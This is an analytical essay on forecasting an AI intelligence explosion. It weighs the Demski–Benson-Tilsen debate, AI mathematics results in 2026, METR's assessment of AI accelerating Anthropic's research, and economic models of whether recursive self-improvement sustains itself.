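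When Demski laid out his own forecast step by step, however, he lowered it to about 30%. He gave superintelligence less than a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2030 if only the size of training runs changed. The most plausible route therefore required one or two more changes as big as reasoning models, early enough for AI to take over much of the remaining work. By the end, both thought something was probably missing, but they disagreed about how much and about whether AI could help find it.

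### How many ideas, and how fast

Benson-Tilsen suggested that a more careful forecast could start from Erlang distributions, which describe how long it takes for a given number of random events to happen. If AGI needs k more ideas, and ideas arrive at an average rate of λ per year, the probability of having them all within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − e^(−λt) × [1 + λt + (λt)²/2! + … + (λt)^(k−1)/(k−1)!]

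Demski counted roughly one major change of method every two years, which gives λ = 0.5. Benson-Tilsen thinks the necessary ideas are deeper and rarer than the changes Demski counted. The table compares Demski's rate with one idea every eight years, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| Ideas still missing | By end of 2030, one every 8 years | By end of 2030, one every 2 years | By end of 2056, one every 8 years | By end of 2056, one every 2 years |
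|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 86% | 98% | Over 99% |
| 2 | 9% | 59% | 89% | Over 99% |
| 3 | 1% | 32% | 72% | Over 99% |
| 5 | 0.02% | 5% | 32% | Over 99% |

At the slower rate, assuming three missing ideas instead of two lowers the probability for 2030 from 9% to 1%, but the probability for 2056 only from 89% to 72%. Nobody can count the missing ideas, and two well-informed people could easily differ by one. This explains how Benson-Tilsen and Demski could look at the same models and arrive at about 1% and 30%.

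The model also shows how much Demski's second reply would change the probabilities. If AI made ideas arrive four times as fast, someone who thought three were missing would move from the slow column to the fast one, and their probability for 2030 would rise from 1% to 32%. But the model leaves out the time needed to turn an idea into a working system, and it assumes all ideas are equally hard to find. If researchers find the easy ones first, the true probabilities are lower.

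### Mathematics as a test of novelty

In July 2025, even Demski was disappointed by AI's mathematics. When he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it typically produced a plausible proof with a basic error in the middle, often assuming what it was supposed to prove. Newer versions made the errors harder to spot. Benson-Tilsen, too, cited poor performance on novel tasks as evidence that something important was missing. Mathematics is a good test of that claim because others can verify a proof, and the training data can't contain the solution to a problem nobody has solved.

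In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to answer ten research-level math questions with AI models. Mathematicians had picked the questions because the answers were unlikely to be in the models' training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models solved more than half of them, with varying amounts of human help.

In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem from 1939. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. It said that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how the map stretches space around each point, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo it. The counterexample meets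 this condition but can't be undone, which anyone can check by calculating the determinant and finding two inputs that give the same output.

OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, followed in September. Kakaes reports in *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, that 10,000 autonomous agents working under OpenAI's mathematicians found a singularity, a point where the equations break down. That settled one of the six Millennium Prize problems still open at the time. In the same dispatch, Kakaes also reports that a language model found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere. Such a structure is roughly a consistent way to describe the whole sphere with complex-number coordinates, and mathematicians had wondered since the mid-twentieth century whether one existed.

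These results refute the claim that language models can't do anything new. Mathematicians who expected AI would only ever rearrange textbook exercises should have abandoned that idea by the autumn. In *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, written just after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Baker (2026) describes colleagues who had insisted they could carry on in the old way for the foreseeable future. He thinks this position will soon look hopelessly naive.

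Benson-Tilsen's own claim was narrower. In the comments on his 2023 essay, he predicted that language models probably wouldn't do three things in the next few years: come up by themselves with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those human mathematicians invent, do insightful science alone, or match the models of the time with 300 times less training data. The discoveries of 2026 most challenge his prediction about science, although people chose the problems and supplied much of the groundwork. Alpöge credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with suggesting the Jacobian problem, and Kakaes describes a long research programme that made the Navier–Stokes result possible. The discoveries don't test his prediction about training data.

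The prediction about concepts is harder to judge. The Jacobian counterexample, the Navier–Stokes singularity and the structure on the sphere are all objects with properties that mathematicians had already formulated. (AI also proved general statements in 2026, so it can do more than search for objects.) The value of a new concept becomes clear when other people build on it, which can take a long time. Évariste Galois used groups to study equations before his death in 1832, but his work wasn't published until 1846 and didn't become standard for decades after that. A concept that an AI proposed this year could be just as important without anyone knowing yet.

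A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay proposed a cleaner test. An AI would be trained without any human mathematics and given only the basic axioms of set theory. To pass, it would have to solve more than 95% of the problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, which would require inventing most of the concepts that human contestants learn from books. Benson-Tilsen said that this would be "really crazy to see" and would probably satisfy his condition about concepts. None of the 2026 discoveries met the terms of this test, because all the models had learned from human mathematics. But an AI could fail the test and still be good enough to take over the search, since human mathematicians learn from books too and AI research doesn't require anyone to reinvent calculus.

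Demski worried about "god of the gaps" arguments, in which critics redefine creativity as whatever AI hasn't done yet. One way to avoid this is to choose the test beforehand. Cole Wyeth, a commenter on the debate, thought AI's real weakness was pursuing goals over long periods, citing how badly Claude had run a vending-machine business. He said he would change his mind if AI's time horizon on realistic software tasks passed 8 to 16 hours, and that competent agents would raise his credence in short timelines above 75%. Seven months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached that range on METR's tasks, which are somewhat tidier than realistic ones, and by Wyeth's own standard this called for a large change of mind.

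AI's results in mathematics may also make it look more capable than it is, because a proof checker lets thousands of agents make Demski's retries quickly and at little cost. In AI research, retries are slower and more expensive. Researchers may need months and a great deal of compute to learn whether a new training method still works in a large model.

Mathew thought the AI's answer to his problem lacked an explanation of why it should be true. One can check that the Jacobian counterexample is correct, he told Fortune (2026), "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story." The missing explanation is a disappointment for mathematicians, but the answer was correct without it. This is a small piece of evidence that people can build superintelligence without a theory.

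### Technologies with and without a theory

Steam engines worked long before anyone could explain their efficiency. Thomas Newcomen used one to pump water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot published the first theory of how much work a heat engine can do in 1824, and physicists formulated the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. By then, the best pumping engines in Cornwall did about twenty times as much work per bushel of coal as Newcomen's. From 1811, a monthly report compared the performance of engines at different mines, so engineers could copy whatever worked.

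Early steam engineers knew some of the relevant science. Seventeenth-century experimenters had shown that air exerts pressure and that condensing steam leaves a partial vacuum, and Newcomen's engine depended on both facts. AI engineers are in a similar position, with scaling laws and useful rules for training but no general theory. They also have measurements to guide them, though less direct ones. Cornish mine owners wanted more pumping for less coal, and the report on their engines measured exactly that, whereas a benchmark score is only a proxy for the ability to do research.

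Daniel Kokotajlo gave Benson-Tilsen animal breeding as an example of people improving something without understanding how it works internally. Benson-Tilsen replied that breeders choose among animals that evolution has already refined for millions of years, whereas AI researchers have nothing comparable to select from. He would expect AGI substantially sooner if researchers were instead modifying and combining digital copies of human brains.

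Language models start from a large share of everything ever written, which people have already refined. Whether that is enough is one of the main disagreements in the debate. Demski thinks training data and current architectures contain, or soon will contain, most of what a model needs to learn how to think. Benson-Tilsen thinks text preserves too little of the thinking behind it. Reinforcement learning has weakened his objection since 2024, at least for problems with checkable answers, because a model that practises on such problems generates its own false starts and learns which ones to abandon.

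The atomic bomb is a much better precedent for people who think theory must come first. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in 1938, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained it. In 1940, Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that about 600 grams of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Their estimate was far too low (the Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium), but it suggested that an aeroplane could carry such a weapon, which made it worth building huge factories to separate the uranium. Engineers couldn't have developed the bomb by gradual improvement, because half the necessary uranium wouldn't produce a nuclear explosion. Physicists trusted the theory so much that nobody tested the Hiroshima design in a full explosion before its use.

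Building AI looks more like building the steam engine than the atomic bomb, since a model with half the desired ability is useful and its makers can learn from it what to improve. An intelligence explosion might still have a threshold. If AI research becomes self-sustaining only once AI does nearly all the work, engineers will get little warning of how close they are to that point, but they can keep improving their models until they reach it.

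Fusion power shows that good theory doesn't guarantee quick success either. Arthur Eddington suggested in 1920 that fusion powers the stars. In 1955, John Lawson worked out what a reactor would have to achieve to release more energy than it loses. For the easiest fuel, a mixture of two kinds of hydrogen, a common version of the condition is

n × T × τ ≥ about 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³

where n is the density of the fuel, T is its temperature in units of energy (kiloelectronvolts) and τ is how long it holds its heat, in seconds. Between the late 1960s and the 1990s, experimenters using tokamaks, which are ring-shaped magnetic chambers, raised this product several thousandfold. Then it hardly moved for a quarter of a century, because the next step required an enormous and expensive machine. Nobody yet runs a commercial fusion power station. Fusion researchers had both a precise target and a steep trend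 towards it, and a forecaster who extrapolated that trend in 1995 would have been badly wrong.

Four cases can't establish how often a technology arrives before its theory. The sample is also biased, because people remember steam engines and forget most of the inventions that never worked. Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to turn lead into gold, but hardly anyone could name a particular failed recipe. Computing has half-forgotten failures too. In 1982, Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason and understand human language. It ended a decade later, far short of its grandest aims.

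The bias can be large. Suppose people attempt 20 technologies without an adequate theory and succeed with 4. If historians remember 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures, their books will contain on average 3.6 successes and 1.6 failures. Readers will conclude that such attempts work 69% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. So the existence of steam engines and maize shows that theory isn't always necessary, but is very poor evidence of how often people succeed without it.

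### How far the missing theory should move a credence

Bayes' rule can put numbers on this dispute, though these figures are illustrative. Someone might start with a 50% credence in an explosion by the end of 2030, and put the chance that nobody would have an accepted theory of general intelligence today at 95% if no explosion is coming and 80% if one is. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 / 0.95, or 0.84, and the lack of a theory lowers the credence from 50% to 46%. With 20% in place of 80%, the ratio is 0.21 and the credence falls to 17%.

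The two results differ only because of how likely it is that an explosion would need a theory. If it doesn't need one, the theory is just as likely to be missing in a world with a near explosion as in any other world, so the probability is 95%. If it does need one, researchers should already have the theory, because they would need time to turn it into a working system. Put the chance that it is still missing in that case at 5%. The figure of 80% then corresponds to thinking that a near explosion would have one chance in six of needing a theory, and the figure of 20% to thinking it would have five chances in six:

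(1/6 × 0.05) + (5/6 × 0.95) = 0.80

(5/6 × 0.05) + (1/6 × 0.95) = 0.20

Everyone agrees that no such theory exists, so a sceptic has to show that one is needed. Benson-Tilsen tries to show this with an argument about bridges, and Demski tries to show the opposite with an argument about retries. The history of technology supports both possibilities, but AI's results in mathematics have made the sceptic's task harder by showing that large-scale trial and error can solve problems many experts expected to take decades.

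Even someone who is fairly sure that a theory is needed might expect AI to find it and put it to use within a couple of years, which would make its absence today less surprising. If the 5% becomes 30%, the credence falls to 30% instead of 17%. The longer window allows still more time, since a theory that arrives in 2040 would be too late for an explosion by 2030 but early enough for ASI by 2056. Suppose that if ASI is coming by 2056 and needs a theory, there is a 70% chance that the theory would still be missing in 2026.

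| Hypothesis, starting from even odds | Is a theory needed? | Chance of having no theory today if the hypothesis is true | Credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion by end of 2030 | Probably not (1 in 6) | 0.80 | 46% |
| Explosion by end of 2030 | Probably (5 in 6) | 0.20 | 17% |
| Explosion by end of 2030, and AI could find the theory quickly | Probably (5 in 6) | 0.41 | 30% |
| ASI by end of 2056 | Probably (5 in 6) | 0.74 | 44% |

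Someone who thinks a theory is probably needed should therefore lower their credence in an explosion by 2030 from 50% to 17%, but lower their credence in ASI by 2056 only to 44%. Benson-Tilsen, who thinks important ideas are missing, similarly gives AGI almost no chance by 2030, but his original median of 2075 leaves a substantial chance within thirty years.

Forecasters can easily count the lack of a theory of general intelligence twice. Researchers had no accepted theory in 2016 either, so its absence can't explain why anyone's forecast has changed since then, and most people who think about AGI already knew this when they chose their prior. Someone who starts at 10% partly because nobody understands intelligence shouldn't then multiply the odds by 0.21 for the same reason, which would lower their estimate to about 2%.

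## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Trials have measured how much AI speeds up individual software developers. In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving and how much of that speedup is due to AI. Nobody has yet measured whether each gain in AI speeds up AI research enough to bring about the next gain, which an intelligence explosion would require.

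### Timing software developers

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers who worked on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each one. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

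That result is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the winter of 2025–26, found that newer models do speed developers up. But METR also concluded that it could no longer rely on this kind of trial. Some developers declined to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Many developers now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on one task is a poor measure of how much they get done.

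Holding back tasks can make a trial greatly understate the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 60% for half of them and by 10% for the rest. The true average saving is 35%. If the developer holds back four out of five of the tasks with the 60% saving, the trial will measure an average saving of only 18%. For this reason, METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than the one in its raw data.

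The 2025 trial is still a reason to be cautious about self-reports. A programmer who would have needed 100 minutes for a task without AI took 119 minutes with it but believed it had taken 80, an underestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

### Anthropic's figures on its own research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI wrote much of it. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

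Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the figure implies about a researcher's total output. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried gives an increase of more than twofold from coding agents alone. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. A simple model of this kind shows how much depends on them:

output = code^a × other work^(1−a)

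If a is one third and other work stays the same, eight times as much code doubles output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. If half the code is padding, output rises only 1.6-fold.

Some of Anthropic's other figures measure single steps of AI research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the company's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. Here AI is improving the tools used to make AI, but researchers still have to decide what to run.

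Anthropic also suggested that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this is very unlikely to be literally true, because AI would have to be as useful as letting every technical employee, without AI, do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. METR (2026) also criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. Among other problems, the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

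The share of research that AI leads is more relevant to full automation. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and they may overlook the same faults as the model that did it. But a constant bias would affect both estimates, so most of the increase would remain.

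*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Benjamin Todd has extrapolated Anthropic's data (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). Todd projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that full automation will plausibly be close by the end of that year. The timing depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in early 2028, while an S-shaped logistic curve through the same two points passes 99% around June 2027.

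The share of research work that AI does is also a poor measure of how much it speeds up research, until that share is close to 100%. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go 10 times as fast, and at 99% 100 times as fast. Most of the gain therefore comes from the last few per cent of the work, which are probably the hardest tasks for AI.

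### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. METR had access from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment. They held around 15 interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR did not ask for or receive permission to try the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

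Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The public part of the evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025 and divided the later rate by the earlier one.

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
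|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5–2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic's models made nearly two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. An index like this has no natural unit, so someone has to decide how large a step it is from solving one set of problems to solving a harder one. If the hard problems of 2026 are only slightly harder than those of 2025, the recent gains are small. METR found that most of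 the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well, so the data can't rule out a ratio as low as 1.1.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier performance, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the comparison misleading. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 could also have exaggerated the change.

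METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so it could include unreleased models. Mowshowitz writes that with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. For example, if the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rises by 9.5 points in six months, this could be a one-off jump of 4.5 points on top of the usual 5, or a lasting increase to 1.9 times the old rate. The next six months would add 5 points in the first case and 9.5 in the second. Newer internal models made the lasting increase look more plausible.

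These later models also weaken the suggestion from the spring that Mythos Preview's jump came from an unusual amount of compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised another possibility, that Anthropic might tune its models to the benchmarks in its own index. Later scores on the same index can't rule this out.

Mowshowitz notes that METR's staff hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, so the doubling they found seems less likely to come from wishful analysis. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

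### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic has used more and more training compute for years, but steady growth in compute can't explain why progress speeds up. For that, compute would have to start growing faster than before. Suppose compute and the efficiency of AI software had each been growing 3.5-fold a year and contributed equally to progress. To double the pace through compute alone, a company would have to increase its compute 43-fold in a year. METR had Anthropic's internal figures for training compute, where an increase of that size would be hard to miss. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration of late 2025, according to a passage quoted by Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*

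Ruling out training compute still leaves other explanations, such as hiring or a lucky run of ideas. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, rather than its share of the research. If the pace has doubled, for example, the company would still be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before without AI.

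Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much credit AI deserves. In Brinsa's account, one researcher said that some experiments used to seem not worth a day or two of work, but that people now test far more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Karthik Tadepalli has a more systematic objection. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training models, but researchers also need compute for testing their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to match. He uses a model from Greenblatt:

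software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If labour and R&D compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect (on a logarithmic scale). Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives 44%, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Tadepalli's argument relies on what Anthropic would have reason to do, so data on the company's actual spending on experiments could confirm or refute it. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had given its researchers more ideas worth testing, AI also contributed to the part of the acceleration that came from those chips. But chips cost money and take time to build, and an explosion driven by software alone would have to continue without extra ones. If Tadepalli is right about the spending, his lower share is therefore the more relevant number for forecasting such an explosion.

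### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to go faster. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose where a finding depended on redacted material. METR acknowledges that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

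Readers can see METR's reasoning about AECI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current acceleration and its analysis of bottlenecks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. These two findings matter more than the doubling itself as evidence for an intelligence explosion, and readers have to take both on trust. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

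In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version of the same report was just below 2, and it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

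### Cotra's extrapolation

METR's assessment is direct evidence that AI is helping to improve AI, but circumstantial evidence about whether this feedback loop will sustain itself, because that requires inferring one year's speed-up from the previous year's. Ajeya Cotra spells out that inference. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) first estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. AI progress depends on training compute and better software. If only software progress speeds up, it has to more than double for total progress to double. For example, if software used to contribute half of all progress, its contribution would have to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5, to raise the total from 1 to 2. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a two- to threefold speedup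 in software progress.

Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays on its old trend, labour has to rise by the square of the increase in software progress, or four- to ninefold. She raises this to a very uncertain tenfold because researchers have already used up the easy ideas. She compares the increase to putting Anthropic's researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This would help more than having ten times as many researchers, because large teams waste effort.

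The tenfold figure roughly matches informal polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much their best internal model sped up their work. The average answer in October was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and the staff may have overestimated the speed-up. If they did so by as much as the programmers did in 2025, the true figure would be 8. Cotra's estimate is also sensitive to its inputs. With an overall speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2, the same calculation gives about a threefold increase in labour before any allowance for used-up ideas. If compute for experiments grew as fast as effective labour, as Tadepalli suspects, the calculation would need no squaring, and doubling total progress would require only a two- to threefold increase in labour.

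Cotra's forecast also assumes that the acceleration compounds, with each speed-up making the next one come sooner. She writes that a naive extrapolation from this assumption implies superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows how compounding can produce such a short timeline. Suppose the first doubling of research speed took one year, ending in October 2026. The time to the next doubling depends on how much more AI has to improve to cause it.

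| Improvement needed for each new doubling of speed | Time taken by the next three doublings | When speed reaches four times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 6 months, 3 months, 6 weeks | April 2027 |
| Twice as much as for the last | 1 year, 1 year, 1 year | October 2027 |
| Four times as much as for the last | 2 years, 4 years, 8 years | October 2028 |

In the top row, all further doublings together take no more than a year, however many there are. No company can do infinitely fast research, so this pattern would eventually break, but AI might be far beyond human level by then. In the bottom row, AI keeps helping through the same loop, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. METR's assessment fits all three rows because it measured only one change of pace. Repeating it in the summer of 2027 could show which row is right. If Anthropic's models were then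 improving at four to eight times the old rate, Cotra's extrapolation would look sound, while a pace still near twice the old rate would be strong evidence against it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Progress must be twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause of the speedup. In a filing for its stock market listing, the company wrote that it might be about to meet this threshold. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Meeting the threshold wouldn't show which row of the table applies.

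### Naam's critique

Ramez Naam (2026) argued against an imminent explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, about six weeks before METR published its findings. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and expects progress to be very fast by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger than current data suggest to sustain itself, even if research were fully automated.

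Smith's main reasons are that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short stretches of research, that each further gain in AI ability should speed up research by less than the last, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money, and that progress had shown no sign yet of accelerating.

METR's findings are strong evidence against Naam's claim that there was no sign of acceleration. His mistake was understandable, because he was working from public evidence and the clearest signs were in models that Anthropic had not released. He had also written that better data were needed and that he could be wrong. A weaker version of his claim still holds, since a pace that has roughly doubled is not yet runaway.

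Naam also suggested that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress, as the remaining problems get harder. If AI had only offset the added difficulty, the pace would have stayed flat. Unless the true figure is near the bottom of METR's range, AI has recently more than offset it, at least at Anthropic and on well-specified tasks.

The evidence supports his other reasons better. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith also describes, find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. Naam would expect this, and Tadepalli's argument about compute for experiments would help explain it. Anthropic may be ahead of OpenAI, where the stretches of automated work are short, but METR's account of Anthropic also mostly describes AI assisting people, with only early signs of more autonomous work in parts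 of model training.

METR did not test Naam's central claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, because even a weak loop can double the pace of research while a company keeps adding staff and chips. Suppose you start with a 40% credence that full automation would lead to self-sustaining acceleration. You might put the chance of seeing a doubling by now at 90% if the acceleration would sustain itself and at 60% if the gains would eventually fade. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so your credence rises to 50%. To change your credence much further, you would need to know how quickly new ideas in AI get harder to find, and whether AI researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

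## When faster research becomes self-sustaining

Once AI does AI research, each improvement enlarges the research workforce but also uses up one of the easier ideas. This process sustains itself only if the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. In economists' simplest model of it, the outcome depends on a single number, r.

### The basic condition

Imagine that AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. Let A be the efficiency of the software, meaning how much AI work each computer can do, and let C be the total amount of research done so far. If we measure both relative to their starting values, the model links them by

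A = C^r

Doubling C multiplies A by 2^r, so r is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Conversely, efficiency doubles when C grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. Meanwhile the workforce has doubled, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Dividing the growth in the work by the growth in the workforce gives the time each doubling takes relative to the last:

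2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Research needed, relative to the last doubling | Time needed, relative to the last doubling | First four doublings, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

If r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing down. Growth is exponential if r is exactly 1 and faster than exponential if r is above 1. An explosion can happen even if ideas get harder to find. In the bottom row, each doubling takes 41% more research than the last, but progress still speeds up.

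The doubling times in that row shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into 12 / (1 − 0.707), or about 41 months. The first ten doublings take almost 40 months and make the software about a thousand times as efficient. The next ten take about five weeks, and the last of those takes 12 hours. Nobody can design, train and test a new AI system in 12 hours by any known method, and a given computer can do only so much useful work however good its software. The equation must therefore stop describing reality some time before month 41, but we can't work out when from the equation alone.

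In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked a broader version of the same question: how much intelligence does an AI gain by using its intelligence to improve itself? He called this the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A nuclear chain reaction grows if each fission triggers more than one further fission on average, and dies out if it triggers fewer. Yudkowsky thought self-improving AI would have a similar threshold. He also drew on human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains, and there is no sign that each further gain in intelligence took exponentially more natural selection. This is some evidence against a barrier just below or just above the human level. We can't use it to estimate r, because natural selection isn't a research programme and may face quite different difficulties.

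### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before research is automated, because humans have been improving software for decades. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of human research effort. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected estimates of this kind in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). For example, the median efficiency gain for computer algorithms in general was 28% a year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of about 4.

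| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under simple constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning from less data | 1.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to image recognition, the field closest to modern AI, where the 90% range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjust for what these figures leave out. Improvements that developers make after the main training run, and methods that let a model think faster, might double r. New abilities, which are mostly not reflected in efficiency figures, might double it again. Their best guess is that r is currently between 1 and 4.

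Those conditions include a rapidly growing supply of computers, which the loop in the model does not have. More computers let researchers run more experiments each year and find the easy improvements at each new scale of training. With compute fixed, Eth and Davidson lower their guess to between 0.5 and 2, a range with the threshold of 1 exactly in the middle on a logarithmic scale.

Both the doublings and the halving are judgements, and the measurements they rest on are rough. A count of researchers, for example, is a poor measure of research effort if newcomers to a fast-growing field are less productive than the people already there. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, describe the data and models behind such estimates as flawed and blame the experts' disagreement on the lack of strong evidence. Their own central figure for language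 models is 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

A feedback loop that eventually slows down could still produce large changes first. In one of Forethought's examples, the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months, and each later doubling takes longer still. With r at 3, the doublings after the first month take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first few weeks, but the difference would be enormous by the end of the third month.

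### Whether researchers can replace computers

AI researchers need compute both to run and to do experiments. If a fixed supply of experiments limits research, adding researchers soon stops helping. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, plentiful labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input sets a ceiling on research. The table shows how much research gets done if compute for experiments stays at today's level and the two inputs start out equally important.

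| Number of researchers, relative to today | Research output if σ = 0.5 | Research output if σ = 1 | Research output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 times | 1.98 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | No limit | No limit |

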